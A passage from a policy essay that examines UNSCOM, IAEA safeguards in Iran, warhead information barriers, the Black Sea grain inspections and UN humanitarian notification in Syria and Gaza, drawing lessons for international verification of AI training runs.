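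The United States never publicly confirmed the second operation in this form. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged the United States had gathered intelligence, but wouldn't discuss whether it had kept this from UNSCOM. He said everything the United States did had been to support UNSCOM. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, so the details of this operation are less certain than those of the first.

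Arms Control Today said the January and February reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, and Iraq had restricted their work for months before that. But the revelations made it very hard to send the same organisation back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC. Its head, Blix, had the UN employ the inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and insisted that governments should give the inspectors intelligence but get none in return. Iraq didn't readmit inspectors until November 2002.

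Carnegie and Carson's vault protects a government that supplies intelligence. At UNSCOM, the supplier abused the arrangement at the expense of the state under inspection. Better rules about leaks wouldn't have stopped this, because nobody at UNSCOM had to leak anything. An intermediary for training runs would need to own its measuring equipment, or at least take apart whatever a government lent it. That may be difficult if only a few American companies understand the hardware. Spies would also have much more reason to hide an antenna in a data centre than in a missile factory, because they could steal the model as well as information about it.

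### Iran after the strikes

Iran's complaint against the IAEA is mainly about what other governments did with the agency's findings. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of providing a justification for the attack, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. Iranian state media also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, but no public evidence confirms this. The United States later joined the attack and bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

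Israel couldn't have prepared such a campaign overnight, so the Board's vote didn't cause the attack, though it may have made it easier to justify. The Board could hardly have withheld its findings for that reason. If it did so whenever someone might use them as a pretext, nobody could take its silence to mean that it had found nothing.

In early July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors still made about a dozen visits by that November, though not to the bombed sites. In September the two sides had agreed in Cairo that Iran would report on its material, but Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said a year later that Iran had never done so. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن نووي إيران* (2026) reports that the agency had heard Tehran would not cooperate until there was political progress. Grossi rejected this condition because Iran's obligations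 don't disappear in a war.

A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that no declared material had gone to weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board made the same kind of finding about North Korea in 1993. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% used in weapons, and nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where that uranium is.

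At the Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate access, pointing out that the agency had lost track of the uranium about 18 months earlier. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, Iran, Russia and China answered that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees against new ones. Grossi considers the inspectors' safety manageable, since the agency also works near the front line in Ukraine, but he can't promise Iran that whatever they find won't be bombed.

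An AI company or its government could reasonably raise the same objection. A notice alone might help a saboteur, and an inspector's finding of undeclared chips would also give a rival a public justification for an attack. After an attack, the owner would have good reason to stop declaring anything.

### Measuring a warhead behind a screen

Engineers have tried to let inspectors check nuclear warheads without learning secrets they could reveal. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted the agency to confirm that plutonium from dismantled warheads stayed out of new ones. Some of the plutonium was still in the form of warhead parts, whose shape, exact mass and isotope mix were secret. Showing these details to the agency's inspectors, who come from all over the world, could also have broken the NPT, which forbids nuclear powers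 to help other states make weapons.

The solution was an information barrier, a device that makes secret measurements but displays only an agreed answer. Engineers at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, built a version with two detectors. One measured gamma rays to establish whether a closed container held plutonium and whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, meaning it had no more than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. The other counted neutrons to estimate whether there were at least 2 kilograms. A computer inside the device compared the results with these limits and switched on green or red lights. The inspectors never saw the gamma-ray spectrum or the mass.

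The initiative ended in 2002 with much of the technical and legal groundwork done, but neither government placed any material under it. The Sarov engineers did not demonstrate their device to American visitors until 2009.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. In their 2009 exercise they swapped roles. The Norwegians played a fictional nuclear power dismantling a warhead, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The information barrier, which the two countries had developed together, checked for the gamma rays the cobalt emitted and reported only whether it had detected them. In a second exercise in 2010, Norwegians inspected a site in Britain, and the hosts had to give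 them enough access to do so without revealing anything sensitive.

The main difficulty was getting both sides to trust the detector. The host would suspect that a device supplied by the inspectors had a hidden memory or transmitter that could leak the secret spectrum, while the inspectors would suspect that a device supplied by the host had a switch that turned the light green whatever was in the container. The inspectors also couldn't take the device home afterwards to examine it, because it might still contain traces of the secret data.

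Britain and Norway responded by agreeing on a simple design and choosing among identical copies at random. The host could build ten devices, and the inspectors would choose one to use and others to take away unused and dismantle. Suppose the host had rigged five of the ten. The chance that the inspectors would use a rigged device and dismantle only good ones would be 28% (5/10 × 5/9) if they took one away, and about 6% if they took three. This assumes that they would recognise a rigged device when they dismantled it, which is why the design has to be simple.

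A green light also would not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any 2-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the Sarov test. The inspectors would still have to use seals and cameras to track the container from the moment the warhead entered the building.

A mutually trusted data centre that released only a pass or a fail would be a building-sized information barrier. Its chips could also be selected at random and dismantled, but this would be less conclusive than dismantling a simple gamma-ray detector. An engineer can understand every component of such a detector, whereas an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs millions of lines of software.

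### Secrets carry over, traces do not

An intermediary for training runs could copy the IAEA's separation of evidence from findings. A company could show it a model's design on the company's own premises, and a government could give it pictures of a suspected data centre. The intermediary would then publish whether the declaration was correct and keep the rest confidential. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, such as the one Belfield proposes, could write this separation into its agreements from the start, along with UNMOVIC's rule that inspectors receive intelligence from governments but give none back.

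The intermediary would have to collect evidence while a training run was under way, because it couldn't detect a secret run afterwards the way the IAEA detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium work. Samples taken in 1992 revealed work done about two years earlier, because plutonium and its waste retain physical evidence of their history. A chip that has trained a secret model is physically much the same afterwards as one that has answered customers' questions. The company can also delete its logs and move the finished parameters on a single disk, so an inspector who arrived two years later would have nothing to sample.

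## The Black Sea grain inspections

For almost a year during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors jointly inspected merchant ships in the waters off Istanbul. They could open a ship's hold and see what was inside, which is not possible with a chip because it keeps no trace of the work it has done. The Black Sea Grain Initiative let the ships carry food from three Ukrainian ports that the war had closed: Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi. Between August 2022 and July 2023, ships made 1,003 voyages from these ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of food to 45 countries, according to the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). Russia and Ukraine both had to clear each ship on its way in and again on its way out.

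### Separate signatures

In Istanbul on 22 July 2022, Ukraine's infrastructure minister and Russia's defence minister signed separate documents with Turkey and the UN, and neither country signed anything with the other. *Grain under fire* (2022), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, describes the two documents as "mirror" agreements. Because the agreements were separate, Ukraine could reopen its ports without making a deal with its invader, and any Russian violation would also break a promise to Turkey and the UN.

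In the agreement, the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, the parties promise not to attack participating ships and port facilities. Duvar English's *Ukraine, Russia sign deal in Istanbul to reopen grain export ports* quotes a UN official calling this a "de facto ceasefire" for those ships and facilities, though the agreement does not use the word. The agreement had a 120-day term and renewed automatically unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change it.

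The UN also signed a separate *Memorandum of Understanding* with Russia the same day, promising to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets.

### What each side feared

Ukraine had mined the sea off its ports to keep Russian forces away, and a cleared channel for grain ships could also have let in warships. Under the agreement, Ukraine kept control of its waters, and its pilots guided merchant ships along safe channels through the minefields. Russian ships were not allowed to escort them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Agreement to export Ukrainian grain, unblock ports signed in Istanbul* (2022).

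Russia feared that ships coming to collect grain would bring weapons, so Russian inspectors helped search them. It also worried that Ukraine might use merchant ships as cover for attacks. To guard against this, all the parties could monitor the shipping corridor remotely, and military ships, aircraft and drones had to keep an agreed distance from it unless they had permission.

### One voyage

In October 2022 the Ikaria Angel, a ship chartered by the UN's World Food Programme, loaded 30,000 tonnes of wheat in Chornomorsk for the Horn of Africa. Such ships first had to register with the Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, where Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN each had a senior official and staff. The centre checked each ship's details and confirmed its loading port. Any of the three governments could block a registration, because the centre worked by consensus.

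The empty ship then anchored in Turkish waters for its first inspection. A mixed team went aboard, checked the documents and crew, and looked for unauthorized cargo or people. In February 2023, a completed inspection took 2 hours and 12 minutes on average.

Once all the parties had cleared the ship, the centre put it on the movement plan, which listed the ships due to use the corridor the next day. Each delegation coordinated the plan with its own military. The plan worked like the notices the UN sends to warring parties about aid convoys. It probably revealed little to Russian commanders, since merchant ships normally broadcast their positions by radio.

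From 26 August 2022, the route between the ports and the Turkish inspection areas was 320 nautical miles, according to *The Joint Coordination Centre announces new shipping route* (2022), a notice from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The trip took about 32 hours at 10 knots. If a ship did something suspicious on the way, any party could ask the centre for another inspection.

After loading, the ship followed another movement plan back to Turkish waters and waited for a second mixed team. If that team found nothing wrong, the ship could continue through the straits to its destination. Russia's main fear was that ships would carry weapons into Ukraine, and inspecting them on the way out did less to address it. In October 2022 the UN coordinator, Amir Abdulla, asked the parties to stop "full-blown" inspections of outgoing ships, according to Reuters' *Ukraine grain backlog prompts call for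 faster ship inspections*. But teams were still inspecting ships in both directions the next year.

### The strike on Odesa

On 23 July 2022, the day after the signing, Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa. Turkey's defence minister said Russian officials had told him that Russia had nothing to do with it. A day later Russia acknowledged the strike and said it had destroyed a Ukrainian warship and a store of American anti-ship missiles.

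The agreement protected only the participating port facilities, so Russia could claim that its targets were not covered. Nobody had the job of ruling on that claim. Ukraine condemned the attack but kept preparing, and the first grain ship left Odesa on 1 August. By 7 October the United Nations (2022) had counted about 600 voyages to and from the ports without a safety or security incident.

### Russia leaves and comes back

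On 29 October, drones attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Russia accused Ukraine of using the shipping corridor for military operations and suspended its participation indefinitely. Ukraine denied the accusation. Martin Griffiths, the UN's humanitarian chief, said the corridor was "just lines on a chart" and gave no cover to either side's forces, according to UN News (2022).

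No ships used the corridor on 30 October, according to the United Nations (2022). The Ikaria Angel set out that day and was one of six loaded ships that had not yet entered the corridor. The UN, Turkey and Ukraine agreed on a movement plan for the next day without Russia's approval and told the Russian delegation which ships would sail. Fourteen ships passed safely on 31 October, including one chartered by the World Food Programme, presumably the Ikaria Angel. Three more followed on 1 November.

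For those two days, Russia received a notice instead of a request for clearance, and it did not interfere with the ships. But the other three delegations agreed to move no ships on 2 November, according to UNRIC's *Black Sea grain deal shipments on hold Wednesday, following Russia suspension* (2022).

Russia returned on 2 November. In its statement, published by The Business Standard as *Russia's statement on resuming participation in Black Sea grain deal*, Russia said that Ukraine had guaranteed in writing that it would use the corridor only in accordance with the Initiative's rules. Ukraine had already accepted those rules in July, so the guarantee mainly gave Russia a way to explain its return. Russia may also have noticed that ships could sail without its participation, so it would lose the right to search them if it stayed away.

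### The queue off Istanbul

Many ships were waiting well before the suspension. In early October about 120 were due for inspection, and loaded ships waited nine days on average. The delays at that stage were partly due to the Initiative's popularity, as more ships kept coming even after the centre had increased its inspection teams from two to four, and sometimes five. On more than 50 occasions inspectors had to return because a ship wasn't ready.

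During the suspension, UN and Turkish inspectors completed 46 inspections in one day, compared with 11 by the joint teams the day before. The plan was to use ten teams. If all ten worked, each inspected about twice as many ships as a normal team, so extra staff explain only part of the increase. However, the inspectors were working in an emergency and inspected only outgoing ships.

After Russia returned, the pace dropped again and kept falling, as the UN's monthly figures show:

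| Month | Food shipped (million tonnes) | Completed inspections a day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| September | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| October | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| November | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| December | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| January 2023 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| February | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| March | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| April | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| May | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| June | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Shippers made up for much of the early slowdown by using bigger ships. In October, 180 ships left with about 24,000 tonnes each, while in March, 88 ships left with about 45,000 tonnes each. Inspections had fallen by almost half, but exports had fallen by only 7%.

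In October most of the waiting ships were full, but by 4 February 2023, 98 of the 120 ships in the queue were waiting to go in, according to CFTS's *Exports through Black sea grain corridor down 25% in January*. At February's rate of 2.5 inbound inspections a day, inspecting those 98 would have taken 39 days.

### Who was slowing the inspections

Ukrainian ministers blamed Russian inspectors, who they said demanded documents that the rules didn't require and refused to work during working hours, according to Latifundist's *10 mln t of Ukraine agri-food products underexported*. Farm Policy News' *Flow From Black Sea Grain Export Deal Slowed by Russia* (2023) includes a Ukrainian complaint that the Russians also stopped at 3:30 p.m., which ended the day's inspections for everyone. Russia's foreign ministry blamed Ukraine, and in April 2023 accused it of demanding bribes from shipowners.

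The UN's figures give Ukraine's account some support. The centre had used three teams since November, according to gCaptain's *Ukraine Grain Deal Misses Target as Russia Slow-Walks Ship Checks*. In February, the teams together completed 5.3 inspections a day, at 2 hours and 12 minutes each, so each team averaged less than four hours a day on completed inspections. Travel between ships, failed inspections and bad weather would account for some of the remaining time, but a short working day would also produce this result.

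Russia's use of delay became much more obvious that spring. From 29 April the centre could not agree to register any ship for Pivdennyi, which had handled more than a third of all exports under the Initiative. A pipeline for Russian ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, ends at the same port. The Initiative allowed ammonia exports, but none had taken place, and Russia said it would limit registrations for Pivdennyi until ammonia was exported.

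By 26 May the centre had only two inspection teams, and 54 ships were waiting to go to Ukrainian ports, according to the United Nations (2023). The UN reported that the parties "did not reach consensus" on any new ship the previous day, but it did not name the party that had objected. Leaving out the name probably helped the UN keep working with everyone, but it also made it easier for whoever was causing the delay to continue.

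A government can use slow inspections to put pressure on the other side without the political consequences of an open refusal. A slow inspection might be thorough or obstructive, and the government can speed up again as soon as it gets what it wants. Under MIRI's later draft treaty, an inspector could delay a training run in the same way by not answering.

### Russia's exit

Russia had also started using the renewal dates as leverage, because shorter extensions meant it could threaten to leave every two months. All the parties extended the Initiative for 120 days in November 2022, but Russia agreed to only 60 days in March 2023 and another 60 in May, according to UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023).

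On 17 July 2023 Russia announced that it was ending the deal. It complained that the humanitarian operation had become commercial and that Ukraine was using the corridor as cover for attacks. It said it would consider returning when it saw "concrete results".

The first complaint has some basis, because 90% of the corn and 60% of the wheat went to high- and upper-middle-income countries. But the agreement did not specify where the food should go, and the share reaching low-income countries was about the same as before the war. The World Food Programme also shipped 725,000 tonnes of wheat through the corridor to countries including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen.

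By the time the Initiative ended, the centre had approved no new ships since 27 June, and only one ship was still in the ports under the Initiative. Russia then bombed Ukraine's Black Sea ports for four days in a row, destroying grain and port facilities, according to UN News' *Russian strikes on Ukraine ports ‘further blow to global food security’* and the UN's account to the Security Council.

### Shipping without clearance

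Russia's defence ministry announced on 19 July that it would treat any ship sailing to a Ukrainian port as a possible carrier of military cargo. In August a Russian patrol ship fired warning shots at a freighter heading for a Ukrainian port on the Danube, and Russian servicemen boarded it for a search.

That month Ukraine opened its own shipping route. Ships stayed close to the western shore and passed through the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. Ukrainian missiles and sea drones had made it dangerous for Russian warships to operate nearby. The first ship left Odesa on 16 August, and by December Ukraine was exporting more food by sea each month than it had in the Initiative's best month. Russia kept attacking the ports and damaged some merchant ships, but its inspectors no longer boarded ships to look for weapons.

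Ukraine needed Russia's clearance only as long as the Russian navy could keep merchant ships away. Russia gave up a useful right to inspect ships in favor of a blockade, which it then failed to enforce.

### Why it lasted a year

The parties' motives can only be inferred, but both had something to gain. Ukraine could sell its harvest and empty its silos. Russia could search ships bound for Ukrainian ports, stay on good terms with Turkey and with countries that needed the food, and hope for easier terms for its own exports. A deal that relies on an intermediary tends to last while each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it, and this was probably the case for most of the year.

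Russia's expected gains then shrank. In a 2023 letter to the UN, Russia complained about the blocked ammonia and about sanctions affecting its farm exports. The UN could ask governments and companies for help, but it had no power to lift sanctions or open the pipeline. According to UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025), the UN kept working on the memorandum for its full three years and held the last consultations in July 2025, two years after Russia had left the Initiative.

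The UN couldn't speed up the inspections because all the parties had to agree on the pace. When Russia suspended its participation in 2022, UN and Turkish inspectors showed that they could search the ships without Russian help. But they couldn't replace Russia's promise not to attack the ships, and in July 2023 they didn't try to continue without it.

### What training runs lack

The United States and China could use similar parallel agreements for training runs. Each would promise a third country, in identical documents, to declare runs above a certain size and not to interfere with the other's declared sites. Neither would have to sign a treaty with its rival, which might make the arrangement easier to defend at home. A government that broke its promise would also damage its relations with the third country.

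But AI has no equivalent of the Turkish straits. A grain ship from Odesa has to pass through them to reach the Mediterranean, so inspectors could hold it there until everyone was satisfied. A training run takes place inside its owner's building. The owner can start it without clearance and send the finished model out over a cable.

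## UN notification of hospitals and aid convoys to warring parties

The daily movement plans for Ukraine's grain ships let Russian commanders know which vessels not to attack. In other wars, the UN sends similar notices about hospitals, warehouses and aid convoys. Aid workers call this humanitarian notification, and armies call it deconfliction, their term for keeping allied forces from firing on each other by mistake. Notification doesn't require a deal between the enemies, as the grain shipments did, because aid organisations can notify each side separately. But nobody inspects the sites, and a notice places no new obligations on the army that receives it.

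An aid organisation typically supplies the GPS coordinates of a building, or the date and route of a convoy. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, usually collects these and forwards them to the armed forces. The notices are mainly for air forces, which often know little about what is happening on the ground. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues, 2022) counts at least 13 such notification systems in 11 settings since 2011, starting with Libya.

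### What the law already protects

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, protects hospitals and aid convoys whether or not anyone has sent a notice about them. *Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict* (Gillard, 2024), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, describes notification as a way of helping armies obey that law. An army must do everything feasible to check that a target isn't civilian, and coordinates from an aid organisation help with this check. If the army isn't sure whether a normally civilian building has a military use, it must presume that the building has none.

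A notice also can't guarantee that a site is harmless. A listed warehouse can become a lawful target if fighters store weapons in it. A hospital can lose its protection too, but only if someone uses it to harm the enemy and the attacker has first given a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply. Whether a site is listed doesn't by itself determine whether a strike on it is lawful.

Removing a site from the list can also give one side military intelligence, which a neutral organisation shouldn't supply. An aid organisation that has lost its warehouse to an armed group may want to withdraw the notice so that nobody accuses it of shielding weapons, but the withdrawal would reveal to the other side that the building's use had changed. One way to avoid this, described in the Chatham House paper, is to update the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons for any removal.

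### Notices that turn into permits

Once a state has agreed to relief operations, aid organisations don't need fresh permission for every trip. Armies may set conditions, such as routes and hours, but a convoy notice should only inform them. In many cases, according to Chatham House, a notice has counted as effective only once the recipient acknowledged it. The recipient could then hold up a convoy by not answering, much as Russian inspectors could hold up a grain ship.

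Some armies took advantage of this, but the UN was partly responsible, because in some countries its own security rules required an acknowledgement before UN staff could set out. Officials were reluctant to drop the rule because they might be blamed if someone attacked the next convoy.

Aid workers gave Bebbington and colleagues examples from two wars. In Syria, some security managers didn't feel comfortable approving a trip until the Russian military had acknowledged the notice. In Yemen, soldiers at checkpoints often let aid workers pass only if they had papers proving they had filed a notice. Elsewhere in Yemen, the same papers could make an organisation look like a partner of the Saudi-led coalition, so some organisations stopped travelling there or stopped sending notices.

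### The relay in Syria

OCHA's system in Syria began in 2014, when an American-led coalition intervened against Islamic State, and later included Russia and Turkey. A UN Board of Inquiry summary, reprinted at length in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, described how it worked. Participation was voluntary and open to any aid organisation. OCHA passed each organisation's submissions to the coalition, Turkey and Russia without checking or changing them. It didn't notify armed opposition groups or the Syrian government, but expected Russia to share the notices with the government, its ally.

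In April 2018, 12 organisations running 60 clinics in the opposition-held north-west joined the system, according to a June 2019 analysis by The Century Foundation, an American policy institute. They did not trust Russia and Syria to respect the law, but they hoped that putting the locations on record would deter attacks. They were also under pressure from donors. The head of the health authority in Idlib, the main opposition-held province, told the New York Times that many wouldn't support a clinic that stayed out. His account is in the newspaper's investigation, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*.

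OCHA didn't check the coordinates, so it passed on any mistakes. One organisation discovered that a pharmacist had logged the wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites. The UN had held the list it submitted for eight months, and nobody had queried it. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, complained of 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone and said that one supposed hospital was a weapons store. The Times found that some of his claims were untrue, but also that at least three relief groups had sent wrong coordinates.

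According to Bebbington and colleagues, some organisations did so on purpose because they didn't trust the armies that would receive the list. That gave the armies a reason to distrust the list.

### Strikes on listed sites

In late April 2019 Syrian forces and their Russian allies began an offensive in north-west Syria. That December, The New York Times reported that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of 182 notified sites since April. All 27 were hospitals or clinics. The Times had compiled its list of sites from the records of five relief groups and public statements by others. (Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* misdates the investigation to 2020.) Local journalists and relief groups had also recorded at least 69 attacks on notified sites since Russia entered the war in autumn 2015, and the Times considered all but a few most likely the work of Russian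 or Syrian forces.

Twenty-seven out of 182 is about 15%, but that isn't a reliable rate for the whole system. OCHA's list for Syria had 778 sites by late 2018, so the Times saw less than a quarter of it. Organisations may also be more likely to disclose that a site was on the list after it has been bombed.

The best evidence against Russia concerns four hospitals. In October 2019 the New York Times used recordings of Russian pilots, among other evidence, to show that Russia had bombed them. All four were on the UN list, according to *Russia Is Bombing Syrian Hospitals* in The Moscow Times.

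### What the Board of Inquiry found

On 30 July 2019 ten countries, including the United States, Britain and France, challenged the UN's failure to investigate 14 attacks, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre. Two days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a Board of Inquiry, which he asked to examine seven incidents. He sent the Security Council a summary of its 185-page report in April 2020, according to UN News (2020). The investigators could not visit any of the sites because Syria did not give them visas.

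In three of the seven cases, OCHA had sent accurate coordinates only to Russia, although its guidance named other recipients too. The sites were health centres in Rakaya Sijneh and Kafr Nabutha and a children's centre in Ariha. Bombs or shells damaged all three between May and July 2019. The Board thought it "highly probable" that the Syrian government had bombed the centre in Rakaya Sijneh, and that the government or its allies had bombed the one in Ariha, but it did not consider the evidence in either case conclusive. It found it only "plausible" that the government and its allies were responsible for the damage in Kafr Nabutha.

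Press reports made the findings sound firmer. A Reuters report, *Russia quits UN system aimed at protecting hospitals, aid in Syria* (Nichols and Perry, 2020), applies "highly probable" to five attacks, on three health facilities (apparently including Kafr Nabutha), a school and a children's refuge. The summary did not name Russia as a perpetrator, which Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, called "deeply disappointing", according to The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020).

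The Board could not establish whether Russia had ever passed the coordinates on to Syria. If Syrian pilots dropped the bombs, Syria could therefore say it had never received the notice, and Russia could say it had not carried out the attack. One purpose of a notice is to stop a party from claiming ignorance, but relying on Russia to forward the notices meant Syria could still do so.

OCHA had told the coalition and Turkey about the Nayrab refugee camp, which was in government territory near Aleppo. On 14 May 2019 projectiles landed there and killed 11 people, five of them children. The Board thought that armed opposition groups or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably fired them. It found no sign that anyone had told the opposition groups about the notice.

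### The seven steps

OCHA had changed its procedure in September 2019, before the Board finished its work. The new version had seven steps:

1. The aid organisation sends its details on a standard form to a central email address.
2. OCHA marks the coordinates on a map and sends the map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the location is right.
4. OCHA gives the notice a reference number.
5. OCHA sends the notice to the coalition, Turkey and Russia, and to the United States and Russia as chairs of the Syrian peace talks group, unless the organisation has asked it to leave some of them out.
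6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge it.
7. The recipients acknowledge it.

The map would probably have exposed the pharmacist's mistakes. The reference number and the acknowledgement would make it harder for an army to deny receiving a notice. But the seventh step depends entirely on the recipients, and Syria's government still wasn't one of them.

The Board recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless an organisation formally objected for security reasons. It also wanted OCHA to involve the relevant opposition groups and consistently ask for acknowledgements. It said organisations should list particular buildings in refugee camps instead of the whole camp. It suggested replacing the word "deconfliction" and calling the system a notification mechanism, partly because some aid organisations had come to think the system replaced legal protections.

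Direct notices to Damascus would have ended the doubt about who knew what. But it would have been hard to persuade doctors in opposition areas to accept them, because the Syrian government had in effect made it a crime to provide health care there. OCHA can ask for an acknowledgement without making a convoy wait for it, so following the advice on acknowledgements need not turn a notice into a permit.

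### Russia leaves

On 23 June 2020, less than three months after the Board's summary, Russia told the UN it would no longer take part. Nebenzia told the Security Council that terrorists had used some of the listed facilities, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Sputnik (2020), another Russian state outlet, reported him saying that Russia would keep avoiding civilian sites, using its own intelligence. The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, said she was shocked and suggested that the aim was to create new obstacles to aid.

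The UN pointed out that Russia was still bound by the laws of war, but OCHA had no way to make it rejoin the system. Participation was voluntary for armies as well as aid organisations, so Russia could leave as soon as the system began to produce embarrassing findings. OCHA could stop sending Russia new coordinates but couldn't take back those it had already shared. Despite Russia's withdrawal, OCHA published new guidance for the Syrian system in April 2021.

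### Did the list help the bombers?

Many aid workers believed that Russia and Syria were using the list to find hospitals. Mark Lowcock, then the head of OCHA, hinted at this in May 2019, when he told the Security Council that many listed sites other than hospitals had escaped attack. He asked why anyone running a hospital would report its location if armies used the information to target it. By July he had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and had received no answer, according to Human Rights Watch. The health chief in Idlib said that after he and his colleagues shared their locations, the bombing became more frequent and more precise.

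Lowcock's observation suggests that somebody was deliberately targeting hospitals, but not that they used the list to find them. Attackers had been hitting hospitals long before these clinics joined, and they kept hitting hospitals that weren't on the list. Of about 120 attacks on Syrian health facilities in 2018, only a handful reportedly struck listed ones. The Century Foundation reprints a record of 25 attacks between 28 April and 28 May 2019 from Mohamad Katoub of the Syrian American Medical Society, which supports hospitals in opposition areas. He marked ten as attacks on notified sites. The Board's findings add an eleventh, the centre in Rakaya Sijneh. The other 14 apparently hit places or people the UN had never told Russia about.

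The dates in the Board's summary can also be explained more simply by the movement of the fighting. OCHA sent Russia the coordinates for Kafr Nabutha 14 months before the damage in May 2019, those for Ariha ten months before, and those for Rakaya Sijneh about four. In Rakaya Sijneh and Kafr Nabutha, the attacks came when the fighting reached the area. A planner could have stored the coordinates until they were useful, but the timing can be explained without assuming that.

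Mistakes in the list provide a small test of whether bombers relied on it, because bombs aimed using wrong coordinates should have fallen in the wrong place. The Times found that the coordinates on file for a hospital attacked in May 2019 were those of an unrelated building about 765 metres to the north, so whoever bombed the hospital got its exact position from another source. One case can't rule out that Russia and Syria used the list in other attacks, and even a wrong entry could have alerted them that there was a hospital nearby.

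On the public evidence, the charge is possible but unproven. Testing it would require comparing how often attackers hit listed and unlisted hospitals in the same districts and months. Even that comparison might mislead, because the clinics most afraid of attack may have been the most eager to join the list. Fadi al-Dairi, whose organisation supported 53 listed sites, assumed that Russia and Syria could find hospitals without the UN's help.

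The list did provide evidence of what Russia knew. An air force that has received a hospital's exact coordinates can hardly claim it mistook the hospital for something else. Some relief workers told the Times their only remaining hope was that a war crimes court might one day hear this evidence. The evidence changed little in the short term. Russia denied the attacks, and by December 2019 it had vetoed 14 Security Council resolutions on Syria.

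### A convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024, just before 11 p.m., three vehicles from the charity World Central Kitchen left a food warehouse in central Gaza after escorting eight aid trucks there. Two had the charity's logo on the roof. The charity said it had agreed on the route with the Israeli army. An Israeli drone fired three missiles at the convoy, killing seven aid workers.

In this case the charity had dealt with the army directly, so it did not depend on an ally to forward the notice. According to Human Rights Watch's (2024) summary, the army's preliminary inquiry found that units at different levels had coordinated poorly, that soldiers had misidentified someone travelling in the convoy, and that firing the second and third missiles broke army rules. The information therefore seems to have stopped inside the army, somewhere between the officers who approved the route and the people controlling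 the drone.

The convoy was one of eight cases that Human Rights Watch documented in which Israeli forces struck aid workers whose location the army already had. None of the organisations received a warning first. The strikes killed at least 15 people:

| Date | What Israeli forces struck | Killed | Israel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | Convoy of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) | 2 | None |
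| 9 December | Guest house of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees | 0 | An error |
| 8 January 2024 | MSF shelter | 1 | Denied it, then told MSF the damage came from an attack on a "terror" target |
| 18 January | Guest house of two medical and relief charities | 0 | Six versions, often contradictory |
| 5 February | UNRWA food convoy at an agreed waiting point | 0 | Admitted it and promised preventive measures |
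| 20 February | MSF guest house | 2 | Troops had identified "terror activity" in the building |
| 8 March | Home of an employee of the charity Anera | 3 | None |
| 1 April | World Central Kitchen convoy | 7 | A "grave mistake" |

An acknowledgement would not have solved the problem. After the strike of 20 February, Israeli officials confirmed to MSF that they had received the building's coordinates. Israeli officials also told Anera by email that its employee's home was being "processed" in their system. An MSF representative said the liaison officers who dealt with aid groups appeared to have little or no influence on the troops.

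Human Rights Watch thinks the pattern raises doubts about both Israel's commitment to the law and its ability to follow it. The public evidence doesn't always show which was lacking. The convoy inquiry describes incompetence, but in most of the other cases the army published no findings and did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch asking about them.

The army announced disciplinary steps and, a week later, set up a new Humanitarian Coordination and Deconfliction Cell. Just Security called this a good start, but noted that Israel had not explained how it would prevent more strikes. World Central Kitchen and Anera, which together had been providing 300,000 meals a day, stopped work for several weeks. When World Central Kitchen resumed in late April, it said it still had no concrete assurance that the army's procedures had changed.

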